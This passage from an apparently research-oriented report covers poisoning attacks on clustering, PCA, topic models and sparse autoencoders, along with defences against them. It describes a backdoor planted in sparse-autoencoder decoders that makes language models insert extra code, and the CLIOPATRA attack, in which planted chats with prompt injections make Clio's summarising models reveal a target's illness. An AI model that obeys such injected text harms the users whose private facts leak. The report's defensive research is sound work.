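$$P_{00} + \varepsilon, \quad P_{01} - \varepsilon, \quad P_{10} - \varepsilon, \quad P_{11} + \varepsilon,$$

where the first index says whether a record has the first feature and the second index does the same for the second. A negative $\varepsilon$ lowers the correlation instead. The correlation changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and setting $\varepsilon = P_{01}P_{10} - P_{00}P_{11}$ removes an existing association altogether. Someone who checks how common each feature is will find nothing, and with 40 features there are 780 pairs to check.

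The researchers trained two kinds of generator, Diffusion-GAN and DDPM-IP, on photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and food (Recipe1M), with ten models for each setting. They then used classifiers to identify the features in the generated pictures. The table gives the average correlation between the two chosen features.

| Features | Generator | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.13 | 0.48 |
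| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Open mouth and lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| High cheekbones and male | DDPM-IP | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Olive oil and eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Vanilla extract and baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.00 | 0.28 |

All six changes went in the intended direction and were statistically significant, though the one for olive oil and eggs is too small to matter much. The frequencies of the individual features did not change significantly. This is good evidence that a structure-targeted attack can still have its intended effect after passing through a large neural network.

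These attacks can require replacing much of the training data. In the researchers' worked example, the strongest possible attack on the cheekbones and sex pair replaces 70,170 of 121,599 training pictures, or 58%. But their replacement pictures came from a reserve set only a third as large as the training set, so they couldn't have replaced that many without reusing pictures. A separate test on the open mouth and lipstick pair varied the attacker's share of the data. A 5% share had no clear effect, 10% raised the correlation significantly, and the effect grew roughly in line with the share up to 30%.

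The researchers call the quality scores for the clean and poisoned generators' pictures nearly identical, but their tests find a significant difference in three of the six cases. The poisoned generator scored worse in two of those and better in one. The researchers argue that a victim would have no clean model to compare against, which is reasonable, since the pictures look alike.

The attack was less reliable with continuous features. The researchers tried to strengthen or weaken the links between the average amounts of red, green and blue in a picture. With Diffusion-GAN, only one of six attempts had a clearly significant effect. With DDPM-IP, an attack meant to strengthen the link between green and blue weakened it instead.

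*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* suggests that the idea would extend to clustering and other unsupervised methods but tests only generators. For PCA, the effect can be calculated. If two features are scaled to a variance of 1 and have a correlation of $r$, the variance is $1 + r$ along the direction in which they rise together and $1 - r$ along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The sign of $r$ therefore determines which of these is the first principal component. In the celebrity photographs, high cheekbones and being male have a correlation of about −0.25. By the formula for $\varepsilon$, replacing about 12% of the photographs brings this to zero, and replacing slightly more turns the first principal component of these two features by 90 degrees. The four outliers at ±10 produced the same turn with a third as large a share of the data, but they were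 easy to spot, whereas every replacement photograph here is genuine.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for features inside a language model. As the model reads text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder encodes the activation $h$ as another list, $z$, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then decodes $z$ into an approximation of $h$:

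$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to keep $\hat h$ close to $h$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, much as analysts name topics by their top words. They can also change the model's behavior by turning some features up or down and replacing $h$ with the resulting $\hat h$.

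In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) planted unwanted behaviour in sparse autoencoders that other researchers had published. They kept the encoder and the language model fixed and retrained only the decoder, on 25 programming tasks with answers that contained an extra line printing "Hello World". When they inserted the altered autoencoder into the language model, the model added that line to programs for tasks outside the training set. The median success rate across layers was 92% for Gemma 3 and 88% for both Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. A second version, meant to act only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, worked in 98.6% of cases at one layer of Gemma 3, but its median success rate across layers was between 9% and 14% for the three models.

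In this backdoor attack, the attacker retrains the autoencoder and distributes the altered file. This isn't data poisoning in the usual sense, because the attacker doesn't slip text into someone else's training data. The learned features also don't change, because the frozen encoder gives the same $z$ for the same activation. A researcher who examined only which texts activate which features would find no difference, even though the decoder now produces different output from those features. Common quality scores changed little for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, but for Qwen3, a measure of how well the language model still predicts text fell from 77% to 60% at one layer.

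Other attacks change the autoencoder's input rather than the autoencoder itself. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) let an attacker replace or add a single token in a short text. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the features activated by the text and those activated by an unrelated text. They report that such changes could manipulate the features in most of their scenarios without much effect on the language model's own activations. This is evasion, because the autoencoder is already trained.

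To poison the features themselves, an attacker would have to influence the text from which the activations come. One possible method exploits the penalty that many of these autoencoders place on the sum of the entries in $z$ to keep the number of active features low. Suppose two concepts correspond to directions of length 1 at right angles, and both appear in the same activation at strength 1. Two separate features represent them with a penalty of 2, while one merged feature pointing between them has a penalty of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Separate features are still better if the concepts usually appear apart. An associative poisoning attack would add enough text in which the concepts always appear together to make a merged feature better, and a researcher might then read the two concepts as one. The amount of text needed depends on how often the concepts occur separately in the rest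 of the training data.

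## What happens when poisoned clusters feed a working system?

Most of the attacks described so far end with an altered topic, cluster or factor. In a working system, that output often goes through further processing. A language model may summarise each cluster, or a classifier may label it, and people then rely on the result. An attacker can therefore exploit these later steps as well as the clustering.

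### How Clio summarises private chats

The AI company Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with these main steps:

1. A small language model reads each chat and writes a short description, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details.
2. Clio computes an embedding of each description.
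3. K-means groups similar descriptions.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few chats or too few separate accounts.
5. A larger language model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary.
6. A language model checks the summaries, and Clio removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.

A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy that people can browse.

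Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats about 20 known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real chats, they found no private information in the final summaries. These tests measured errors that occur without an attacker, but anyone who can open a Claude account can add chats to the data that Clio clusters.

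### Building a cluster around one person

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how planted chats could reveal what another person told the assistant. Suppose a woman asked the assistant about a symptom and mentioned an illness she has. The attacker knows her age, her sex and the symptom, and wants to learn the illness. If Clio discards clusters of fewer than 50 chats, the attacker plants 49 chats about a patient who matches her. Clio discards these on their own, but if her chat joins them, the cluster reaches the minimum and Clio publishes a summary.

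The minimum cluster size is meant to keep any one person from standing out, but here the attacker reaches it with planted chats. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so a real attacker would have to spread the planted chats across enough accounts to meet that requirement.

The planted chats also contain prompt injections, which are text in a language model's data that the model treats as instructions. Some keep the first model from rewording the planted text, and others lead the summarising model to mention the illness.

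In this attack, clustering puts the woman's description and the attacker's instructions before the same model. If they landed in different clusters, the model that followed the instructions would have no private fact to reveal. Prompt injection then affects what the model writes. Clio asks for a title that reflects most of the cluster, so without the injected instructions, a summary of 49 near-identical descriptions and one other would probably describe the 49.

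K-means makes the first part fairly easy. The planted descriptions are very close together, so giving them their own centre greatly reduces the total squared distance. The target then joins them if that centre is closer to her description than any other centre. This attack builds a new cluster around somebody else's sample, whereas the obfuscation attack on handwritten digits moved the attacker's own samples into an existing cluster.

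### How often did the attack succeed?

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed synthetic medical chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models, and repeated the attack for 100 targets. The attacker knew each target's age, sex and one symptom. In the most cautious version, the attacker answered only if a summary matched these facts and named a disease.

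They ran the copy with four families of language models. The table shows how far the attack got with each.

| Language models | Disease survived in the description | Target joined the planted chats | Attacker gave an answer | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73% | 89% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 39% | 46% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 51% | 52% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 49% | 43% | 17% | 100% |

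The paper's headline success rate, up to 65% at nearly 100% precision, comes from tests with Qwen. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude, and with Claude models the cautious attacker answered for only 17 of the 100 targets. All 17 answers were correct. Guessing from the known facts alone would have been right for four of them. With so few answers, the true precision could be as low as about 84%.

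With Claude, the two parts of the attack were about equally hard. The target was clustered with the planted chats in 43% of cases, and the attacker then obtained an answer in about 40% of those. With Qwen, the rates were 89% and 73%.

The attacker also can't control whether the first model removes a fact, and the summary can't reveal a fact that has been removed. In a second test, the targets were programming requests that contained a secret key and asked for it to appear unchanged. The attack recovered the key every time the first model included it in the description, which happened for 56% of the requests.

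Annamalai and colleagues separately tested Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease, this time with five known symptoms per target. The checking models flagged none of the summaries and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating. The stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places and that the ages, sexes and symptoms were common. But someone who already knows most of a person's details can recognise that person from the combination, even when each detail is common on its own.

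A person reading the summaries might notice one that describes a single patient, so the researchers made a version of the attack that disguises the disease as part of an unrelated request. With Claude models, the attacker had no answer for 75% of targets, barely changed from 74% without the disguise. About 15% of the disguised summaries still mentioned an age, sex or symptom.

### Leaks without an attacker

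Summaries can also expose private text without any poisoning. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests this with 3,000 synthetic conversations, many of which contain "canaries" (made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive strings that are easy to search for). It groups the conversations with k-means and summarises each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one.

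That rate overstates the risk to any one person. Each summary quoted only a few conversations, so only 51 of 1,835 canaries appeared, or about 3%. Mehta attributes the leaks to how the summaries were written, not to the clustering. A summary that lists only a cluster's typical words would be unlikely to include one person's email address.

Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and removed strings that looked like contact details or canaries. No canary leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The filter was designed to recognise canaries, so this result is weak evidence about whether private facts in ordinary words, such as a diagnosis, would leak. Mehta applied both safeguards together, but the filter probably prevented most of the leaks, since a large cluster can still contain an email address that ends up in its summary.

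### Would the attack work on the real system?

Anthropic analyses far more than 1,000 chats at a time, and the attack became less effective as the data grew. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could get an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 real chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 chats, so the number of clusters rose from about 20 to about 2,000. With more cluster centres, the target's description is more likely to be closer to one the attacker doesn't control.

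Planting more chats didn't solve this problem. Among 100,000 real chats, raising the number of planted ones from 49 to 1,000 increased the share of targets that joined them from 5% to 9% with Claude, but lowered it from 36% to 33% with Qwen. Once the planted chats have their own centre, extra copies don't bring it any closer to the target. They can also make the target's description less likely to be summarised, because the summarising model reads only a sample of each cluster. If it reads 50 descriptions out of 1,001, the target's has about a 5% chance of being among them.

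The question became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic let three outside research groups run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published the resulting summaries. Each study used about 250,000 conversations. The researchers never saw the conversations, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it.

Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a privacy group at Imperial College London. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the auditors had two weeks, the published clusters and $1,000 of Claude credits. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make summaries less likely to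 repeat such wording.

The appendix discusses an attack using planted chats but describes it as "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes a study's time window only after the study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to survive random sampling, form a tight cluster and pass automated and human review.

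Sampling is a serious obstacle for an attacker. Suppose a study includes one chat in every 1,000. The attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the study, and the target's chat would have a one in 1,000 chance of being included. A higher minimum would multiply the number of planted chats and accounts needed.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publication. They say the company acknowledged the general risk, questioned whether the attack was feasible and described possible countermeasures, including better filtering of private details and tighter access to Clio. The researchers doubt these countermeasures will be enough. They cite Anthropic's own misuse reports as evidence that malicious actors routinely send very large numbers of conversations. They would prefer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much one record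 can affect the output.

They mainly object that the audit left out an attacker with inside knowledge. An outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, might know a study's question and roughly when it would take place. Anthropic considers people who plant chats separately from malicious researchers and finds neither a serious risk, but it doesn't discuss someone who is both. The audit couldn't settle this because the auditors worked from finished clusters and couldn't plant anything. Even an insider couldn't control which chats were randomly sampled, though, so the attack looks much harder to use against a chosen person in the real system than in the experiments.

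### Hiding a botnet from its detector

In other systems, an attacker wants to keep a cluster from being recognised. In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) studied Pleiades, a commercially deployed system that detects botnets (networks of infected computers under one controller). Some malware looks for its controller by generating long lists of domain names and trying each in turn. Most of these domains don't exist, so the lookups fail.

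Pleiades clusters non-existent domains that the same computers tried to reach. A classifier then compares the spelling of the names in each cluster with that of names used by known malware families. Malheur and AnDarwin cluster programs by their own behaviour or code, but in Pleiades a domain's position depends on the lookups of every computer in the network. An attacker who can't see the whole network therefore can't calculate a domain's exact position.

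Chen and colleagues rebuilt the detector and ran it on 12 days of traffic from a large telecommunications company, with about 262,000 computers and 1.8 million non-existent domains a day. They compared attackers who had all of this traffic, attackers who had similar data from a university, and attackers who had only public information and data from their own infected computers. All three kinds of attacker also knew the detector's algorithms and settings.

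In the first attack, whenever an infected computer looks up one of the malware's domains, it also looks up a harmless-looking decoy built from common English words. Each real domain and its decoy then have exactly the same visitors, so the clustering puts them together. The classifier receives a cluster in which half the names look harmless.

The classifier mislabelled one of 267 botnet clusters before the attack and all of them afterwards. Even when the attackers were the least informed, it gave the true malware family a probability of zero in 84% of the new clusters. Attackers with the defender's full data had no clear advantage, because the decoys work for any group of domains that share visitors. The least informed attack was just as damaging with two other clustering methods, reducing accuracy from 80% to 2% with one and from 89% to 0.8% with the other.

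The extra lookups might have drawn attention, but about 91% of the infected computers were already in the top 5% for the number of non-existent domains they tried to reach. The others rose on average from the 70th to the 89th percentile, which still left them below many uninfected computers.

The second attack makes the botnet's shared pattern too weak to detect. Pleiades compresses the table of computers and domains with a factorisation similar to PCA and, in this test, kept 35 dimensions. The compression can lose small groups of domains, which then end up in a cluster with tens of thousands of unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues tried the attack with ten infected computers and 618 domains. An attacker with the full data could hide the domains by cutting their number to 380, even if all ten computers looked up every one.

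The attacker gave up surprisingly little by doing this. The ten computers had originally made 48% of the 6,180 possible pairings of a computer with a domain. When each computer was paired with all 380 remaining domains, they made 3,800 pairings, or 61%. The botnet therefore had more connections than before, though it used fewer domains.

Attackers without the network data couldn't check whether they had hidden successfully. If they chose the number of domains and the number of computers per domain at random, they would succeed about 75% of the time. That figure counts every combination equally, including many with so few domains or lookups that the controller would struggle to manage the botnet.

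A larger network made the attack easier to hide. When Chen and colleagues kept only a tenth of the computers, most versions of the second attack failed. With more traffic, 35 dimensions captured less detail about any one small group. In CLIOPATRA, by contrast, the number of clusters grew with the data, and the attacker found it harder to reach a particular chat.

Chen and colleagues classify both attacks as evasion because the classifier had already been trained on clean data. But Pleiades runs its clustering again on each day's traffic, so the attacker's lookups change the clusters it finds. In this report's terms, the attacker poisons the clustering to evade the classifier that follows it.

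### Manipulation outside the laboratory

Coordinated activity can affect the structure a model learns even if no one designed an attack on the model. If a campaign submits thousands of copies of one comment on a proposed rule, a program that sorts comments by theme will report a large theme. This is flooding, and a simple count of the comments would show the same thing. Showing that the campaign changed the learned structure would require evidence that the program also grouped other people's comments differently than it would have without the campaign.

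When the number of clusters is fixed, enough copies of one comment can make k-means merge other people's clusters, as outliers did earlier. For the six points on a line, this takes at least five copies at 20. In a system with thousands of clusters, a flood that takes up one of them should usually have little effect on other people's data, because plenty of clusters remain.

Anthropic recognises in its appendix that someone might plant chats to make a topic appear or look larger than it is. It classes this as a threat to research integrity, not privacy, and considers it impractical for the same reasons. However, this attacker doesn't need any particular person's chat to be in the sample. If a study samples one in every 1,000 chats, 250,000 in total, an attacker who planted 50,000 would get about 50 into the sample, perhaps enough for a small cluster. To make the topic 1% of the study, the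 attacker would have to plant about 2.5 million. Anthropic advises researchers not to use the size of these clusters to measure how common a behaviour is, and the sizes can change from run to run even without an attacker.

Tamkin and colleagues report that coordinated accounts have formed recognisable clusters in Clio. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators used the cluster to find the network, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Another large cluster came from accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. For safety investigations like these, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts.

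These users contributed to Clio's findings, but they were trying to abuse Claude, not influence the clustering, and the clusters exposed them. Tamkin and colleagues don't compare the results with a run without the coordinated accounts, so we can't tell from these cases whether those accounts changed how anyone else's chats were clustered.

Chen and colleagues found real attempts to evade detection in the telecommunications traffic. The attempts failed, and the researchers used them as extra training examples for the classifier. This is evidence that attackers try to defeat such detectors in practice, but not that they have succeeded in changing the clusters.

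## How can poisoning be detected or limited?

Many defences against poisoning need labelled data. Chen and colleagues could reuse failed evasion attempts because their botnet detector ended in a classifier trained on labelled examples. Reject On Negative Impact uses labels to measure accuracy. Activation Clustering searches each labelled class for a group of samples that the network represents differently from the rest, since mislabelled samples often form such a group. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* points out that someone defending a clustering model has no labelled data for these checks.

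A defender without labels could instead remove each point in turn, rerun the algorithm and see how much the clusters change. Under single linkage, the two added points at 4.67 and 7.33 merged {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}. Removing either one separates the groups again, so the test finds both. But if the attacker adds each point twice, removing one copy leaves the other in place and the groups stay merged. The test can also flag genuine data. If an app changes a little with each release, so that each version resembles only the ones just before and after it, removing a version from the middle of the series would split that cluster too.

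### Reading the documents

Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts read the documents with the highest proportion of a suspicious topic. They didn't test this against their own attack or against an attacker who expected it. These are the right documents to check, because the attack mostly alters documents already devoted to the topic. An attacker who knew about the check could instead alter documents with a greater mix of topics, but would then have to add more words.

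An analyst can read an altered document without noticing the alteration. In the "marijuana" attack, nearly every altered document gained a single word. If an attacker altered 320 of 1,000 documents that deal mainly with legislation, an analyst who read 20 at random would see about six altered ones, but a debate that mentions marijuana once isn't suspicious.

Looking up every document that contains the odd word would probably help more. Hundreds of passing mentions and no debate about drugs would be a strange pattern. This search can't reveal deletions, such as the missing mentions of "Iraq". For public records, the analyst can find both additions and deletions by downloading the official text again and comparing it with the copy in the corpus. The comparison doesn't help with documents the attacker was entitled to submit.

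People also have predictable habits that an attacker can exploit. In *How to trick the Borg*, Sabottke, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared how 65 security analysts and DBSCAN discover attacks on a real website. They drew up threat models for both, then evaluated two attacks on DBSCAN and a defence. They discuss hybrid systems, in which analysts and software make up for each other's weaknesses. However, finding attacks on a website is a different task from noticing that someone has tampered with a set of clusters.

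### Removing suspicious points

Crussell and Kegelmeyer ran the most direct test of a filter for poisoned clusters when they tried to remove the fake apps that bridge AnDarwin's clusters. Their defender has no labels to train on, so she simulates the attack. She divides the apps into two parts, plants bridges in one part, and trains a classifier to tell the planted apps from the real ones. She then uses the classifier to clean the other part. The classifier's inputs are outlier measures, which describe how unusual an app is compared with those around it.

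The filter restored most of the accuracy lost to the mergers. Crussell and Kegelmeyer plot plagiarism detection accuracy before and after filtering for up to about 100 mergers, and describe the recovery as near-perfect even when the defender had trained on only five simulated mergers. The filter worked as long as the defender assumed less tampering than had taken place. When the attacker merged the clusters with the most original apps first, accuracy fell faster and the recovery was less stable when there were many mergers.

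These tests favour the defender, because she simulated the same merging strategy the attacker used. Crussell and Kegelmeyer say that training on one strategy and testing on another would be more realistic, and leave it to future work. They also didn't try an attacker who knew about the filter. Such an attacker could publish several slightly different copies of each fake app, so that none looked isolated. With ten copies of each, a bridge of two apps would become one of 20.

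A filter also removes some genuine data. Each fake app in a bridge combines features from two unrelated apps, and so does an app that a plagiarist assembled from two victims' code. The filter could therefore delete some of the apps that AnDarwin is meant to find.

Experience with classifiers suggests that defences that work against attackers unaware of them stop working once attackers adapt. Attackers have defeated classifiers' outlier filters by placing poisoned points close together, and by adding the filter's rules as constraints in their optimisation problem. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, reports that poisoning can still succeed while evading existing defences, including spectral ones, which look for unusual directions in the data. That work used mislabelled data, but placing poisoned points close together would also help an attacker whose data have no labels.

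Clustering can be used to filter out poisoned data. *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* (Zhang, Cushing and Grosso, 2022) uses DBSCAN to clean an intrusion detector's training data without prior knowledge of what normal data look like. The defender can discard the points that DBSCAN marks as noise. An attacker who knows the settings can avoid that label by submitting enough similar records to form a dense group. If DBSCAN's density threshold (MinPts) is 5, five near-identical records are enough.

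*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many poisoned samples an attacker would need to get a later attack past DBSCAN and two other detection methods. It checks these estimates against the numbers needed to hide real anomalies in standard test datasets. Such estimates help a defender judge whether an attacker could realistically submit enough samples. If hiding an attack takes three samples, for example, almost anyone who can submit data is a threat. The estimates don't detect poisoning that has already happened.

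### When a planted cluster looks like a genuine one

A filter that sees only the text of documents can't tell poisoned ones from genuine ones with the same text, however well it measures outliers. Suppose a government agency receives 1,000 comments on a proposed rule, and 50 of them complain about its effect on beekeepers. Fifty beekeepers might have written them, or one company might have written all 50, varying the wording and details as real beekeepers would. If the texts are the same in both cases, a filter that rejects the company's comments 90% of the time will also reject the beekeepers' comments 90% of the time.

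Attackers rarely imitate a genuine group perfectly, so detection is often possible. But rare genuine groups tend to look suspicious for the same reasons as planted ones: they are small, compact and far from everything else. Examples include the first few samples of a new malware family and patients with a rare disease. A defender who deletes every such group loses some of the discoveries that unsupervised learning is used to make.

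Outside information, such as who sent the texts and when, can settle whether a cluster is genuine. The agency could check whether the beekeepers' comments came from real people, or whether all 50 arrived within a minute. Anthropic's investigators could trace the clusters of coordinated chats they found in Clio to particular accounts. The text of the beekeepers' comments contains no such evidence.

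### Methods that tolerate some bad data

The defender can also leave suspicious points in the data and choose a method that gives them less influence. Statisticians measure a method's tolerance of bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. An attacker can move the mean of 100 numbers any distance by adding a single value. Doing the same to the median requires adding 100 values, which make up half of the resulting data, so the median's breakdown point is one half.

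Like the mean, k-means is sensitive to extreme points. Trimmed k-means reduces this sensitivity by leaving out a fixed number of points, chosen so that the rest fit as well as possible. In each round, the algorithm sets aside the points farthest from their nearest centre before it recomputes the centres. An added point at 26 made the best k-means solution merge all six original points into one cluster. If trimmed k-means can leave out one point, it drops 26 and keeps the two natural clusters, with a total squared distance of only 4.

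Trimming stops protecting the clusters when the attacker plants more points than the algorithm may trim. With two planted points at 26 and only one point to trim, the best solution gives both planted points their own cluster, merges the original points and discards either 0 or 12. Its total squared distance is 110.8, compared with 172.75 for keeping the natural clusters and trimming one planted point. A larger trimming allowance risks discarding genuine data. If the genuine clusters have 1,000, 1,000 and 30 members, trimming 5% of the points could remove the smallest cluster altogether.

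Trimming also doesn't remove poison in the middle of a cluster. In the earlier example where the attacker moved a point from 10 to 21, trimming one point discards the genuine point at 12, as it would on the clean data, and keeps the altered one. The attacks described earlier targeted ordinary k-means, so they provide no evidence of how well the trimmed version would resist an attacker, informed or not.

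The breakdown point describes how far a centre can move, but an analyst usually cares more about who is grouped with whom. For this, statisticians use the dissolution point. They compare an original cluster $C$ with each cluster $C'$ in the new result, ignoring any added points, by

$$\frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|}.$$

The cluster has dissolved if this similarity is at most one half for every $C'$. The dissolution point is the smallest share of added points that can dissolve the cluster.

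When {0, 1, 2} merges with {10, 11, 12}, each original cluster has a similarity of 3/6 to the result, so both dissolve. If a cluster of 100 merges with one of 1,000, the larger has a similarity of 0.91 to the result and survives, while the smaller has a similarity of 0.09 and dissolves. One distant point can dissolve a large cluster under k-means. It can't do so under single linkage cut at a fixed height, but a short bridge of points can. A method can therefore tolerate outliers well and bridges badly, or the reverse.

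### A robust version of PCA

Rubinstein and colleagues built Antidote, a detector, to resist the poisoning of network traffic data. It uses an algorithm called PCA-GRID, which measures spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of variance. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their own median, so one extreme distance counts no more than any other in the upper half.

In the earlier example with 100 points, adding four points at ±10 on the second axis turned PCA's leading direction by 90 degrees. If the clean points follow a bell curve, the same four points turn the direction with the greatest median absolute deviation (MAD) by only about 8 degrees. Moving them farther out reduces their effect further, because a smaller turn is then enough to put them in the upper half of the absolute deviations.

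An attacker who knew that the detector used the MAD would choose different points. Thirty points about 0.94 from the centre, half on each side along the second axis, would turn the leading direction by the full 90 degrees. They would make up 23% of the data and look ordinary. In this example, the robust method raises the number of points an attacker needs from 4 to about 30, but doesn't prevent the attack.

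Antidote also sets its alarm threshold differently. The original detector assumed that the part of the traffic its model didn't capture followed a bell curve. Rubinstein and colleagues saw that large values were more common than a bell curve predicts, so they set the threshold with a Laplace distribution, which gives large values a higher probability.

The researchers tested ordinary PCA and Antidote on traffic from Abilene, a research network in the United States. The weakest attacker added traffic at random times. Another watched the link it controlled and added more when traffic was already heavy, which increases the variance efficiently. The strongest knew all past and future traffic and could add traffic anywhere. Poisoning distorted ordinary PCA's model significantly but had little effect on Antidote's. Antidote also rejected more of the contaminated training data and protected nearly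 all routes. Without poisoning, the two detectors' error rates differed only slightly.

The experiment doesn't include an attacker who plans the poison against the MAD and the new alarm threshold, though that attacker matters most for judging Antidote. Even the strongest attacker tested, whose powers Rubinstein and colleagues concede are unrealistic but include as a hard test, plans the poison against ordinary PCA. One who planned it against Antidote might do better, as the 30-point example suggests.

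### What mathematical guarantees assume

Some robust methods have proven guarantees even against an attacker who knows the data and the algorithm. The theory is most developed for Gaussian mixtures, in which every cluster is a bell-shaped cloud of points. Many of these methods rely on the fact that a small group of points can't move an average far without also increasing the variance.

Suppose a cloud of data points has a variance of 1 in every direction and an attacker controls 5% of the points. Moving the average by 1 requires placing them 20 away from the true centre, which raises the variance in that direction to about 20. The algorithm searches for directions with too much variance, removes the most extreme points along them, and repeats. Moving the average by only 0.2 requires a distance of 4, which raises the variance to about 1.7. This smaller increase is much harder to distinguish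 from chance, so the method limits the damage instead of eliminating it.

The guarantees for whole mixtures require more assumptions. The clean data must come from bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters that are far enough apart to distinguish, and the defender must know an upper limit on the share of the data that an attacker planted. Every genuine cluster must also be larger than the planted share. Any method needs some version of this last condition, because an attacker who can replace 5% of the data can delete a cluster that holds 3%, or invent one of the same size.

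Text and malware data fit these assumptions poorly because neither forms bell-shaped clouds. Most words never occur in a given document, and Malheur represents programs as ones and zeros. A proof that covers every possible attacker is stronger evidence for a defense than an experiment with one attacker who is unaware of it, but the proof applies only to data that satisfy its conditions.

### Refitting the model and limiting each source

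An analyst can fit the model to many random subsets of the data and distrust any structure that appears in only a few of them. This should work well against thin bridges, where an attacker places a few points between two clusters to make them merge. If each subset contains a random half of the points, only a quarter of the subsets will contain both points of a two-point bridge, so the merger will appear in at most a quarter of the runs. An attacker who expected this could put five points at each position instead of one. About 94% of subsets would then contain at least one point from each position, but the attacker would have to add ten points instead of two.

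Random subsets do little to counter planted words spread thinly through a corpus. A random half of the documents contains about half of the planted occurrences of "marijuana" and about half of the other words in the legislation topic. So the word's share of the topic stays roughly the same, and the attack appears to be a stable feature of the data.

Leaving out one source at a time is a better test for such attacks. The analyst groups the documents by author, account or website, then refits the model without each group in turn. If one account planted every copy of the word, the word disappears from the list when that account is left out. The test takes one refit per source, and it flags any honest source that is the only one to cover a subject.

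An attacker can defeat the test of leaving out one account at a time by spreading the planted word across several accounts, which takes little extra text. In the illustrative topic, the word needed 354 occurrences to reach the top ten. If the attacker divides the occurrences equally among ten accounts, any nine of them must supply 354 for the word to stay in the top ten when the analyst leaves one out. The attacker therefore needs about 393 occurrences in all, or 11% more text.

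Capping how much each source may contribute makes obtaining accounts the attacker's main difficulty. If each account may submit five documents and each document contains one planted word, planting 354 words takes 71 accounts. The cap deters attackers more where accounts are harder to obtain. A free email address may be enough to comment on a proposed rule, while opening 71 developer accounts in an app market may cost money and require identity checks. The cap also discards honest data from prolific contributors.

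The earlier experiments on LDA and clustering didn't include these refits or caps, so the figures above are calculations, not test results. Researchers have experimented with a related idea in anomaly detection. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a system in which many computers each record which programs launch which others, and a server combines their local models. One attack fills a local model with rare but unrelated events, which lowers the thresholds for flagging an event as anomalous. The security company divides the possible defences into detecting and discarding poisoned local models, and normalising or trimming each model before the server combines them.

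Normalising the models caps each computer's influence. If 200 computers take part and the server gives each model the same total weight, one computer controls 0.5% of the result whether it reports 50 events or 50,000. To gain more influence, an attacker has to compromise more computers instead of inventing more events. The F-Secure system learns how often events occur, so its experiments don't show how well a cap would protect topics or clusters.

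### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect an algorithm's output. The algorithm adds randomness, so that it could plausibly have produced the same output without that record. If two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, the probability of any result changes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. An attacker who plants $k$ records changes the dataset $k$ times, and each change can contribute the same factor again. For an algorithm $M$ and any set of outputs $S$, this gives

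$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten planted records can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2.7. If a word had a 1% chance of entering a topic's top ten on clean data, the attacker could raise that to no more than 2.7%. At around 46 records, the limit for that word reaches 100% and the guarantee becomes useless. With 100 records, the maximum factor is about 22,000.

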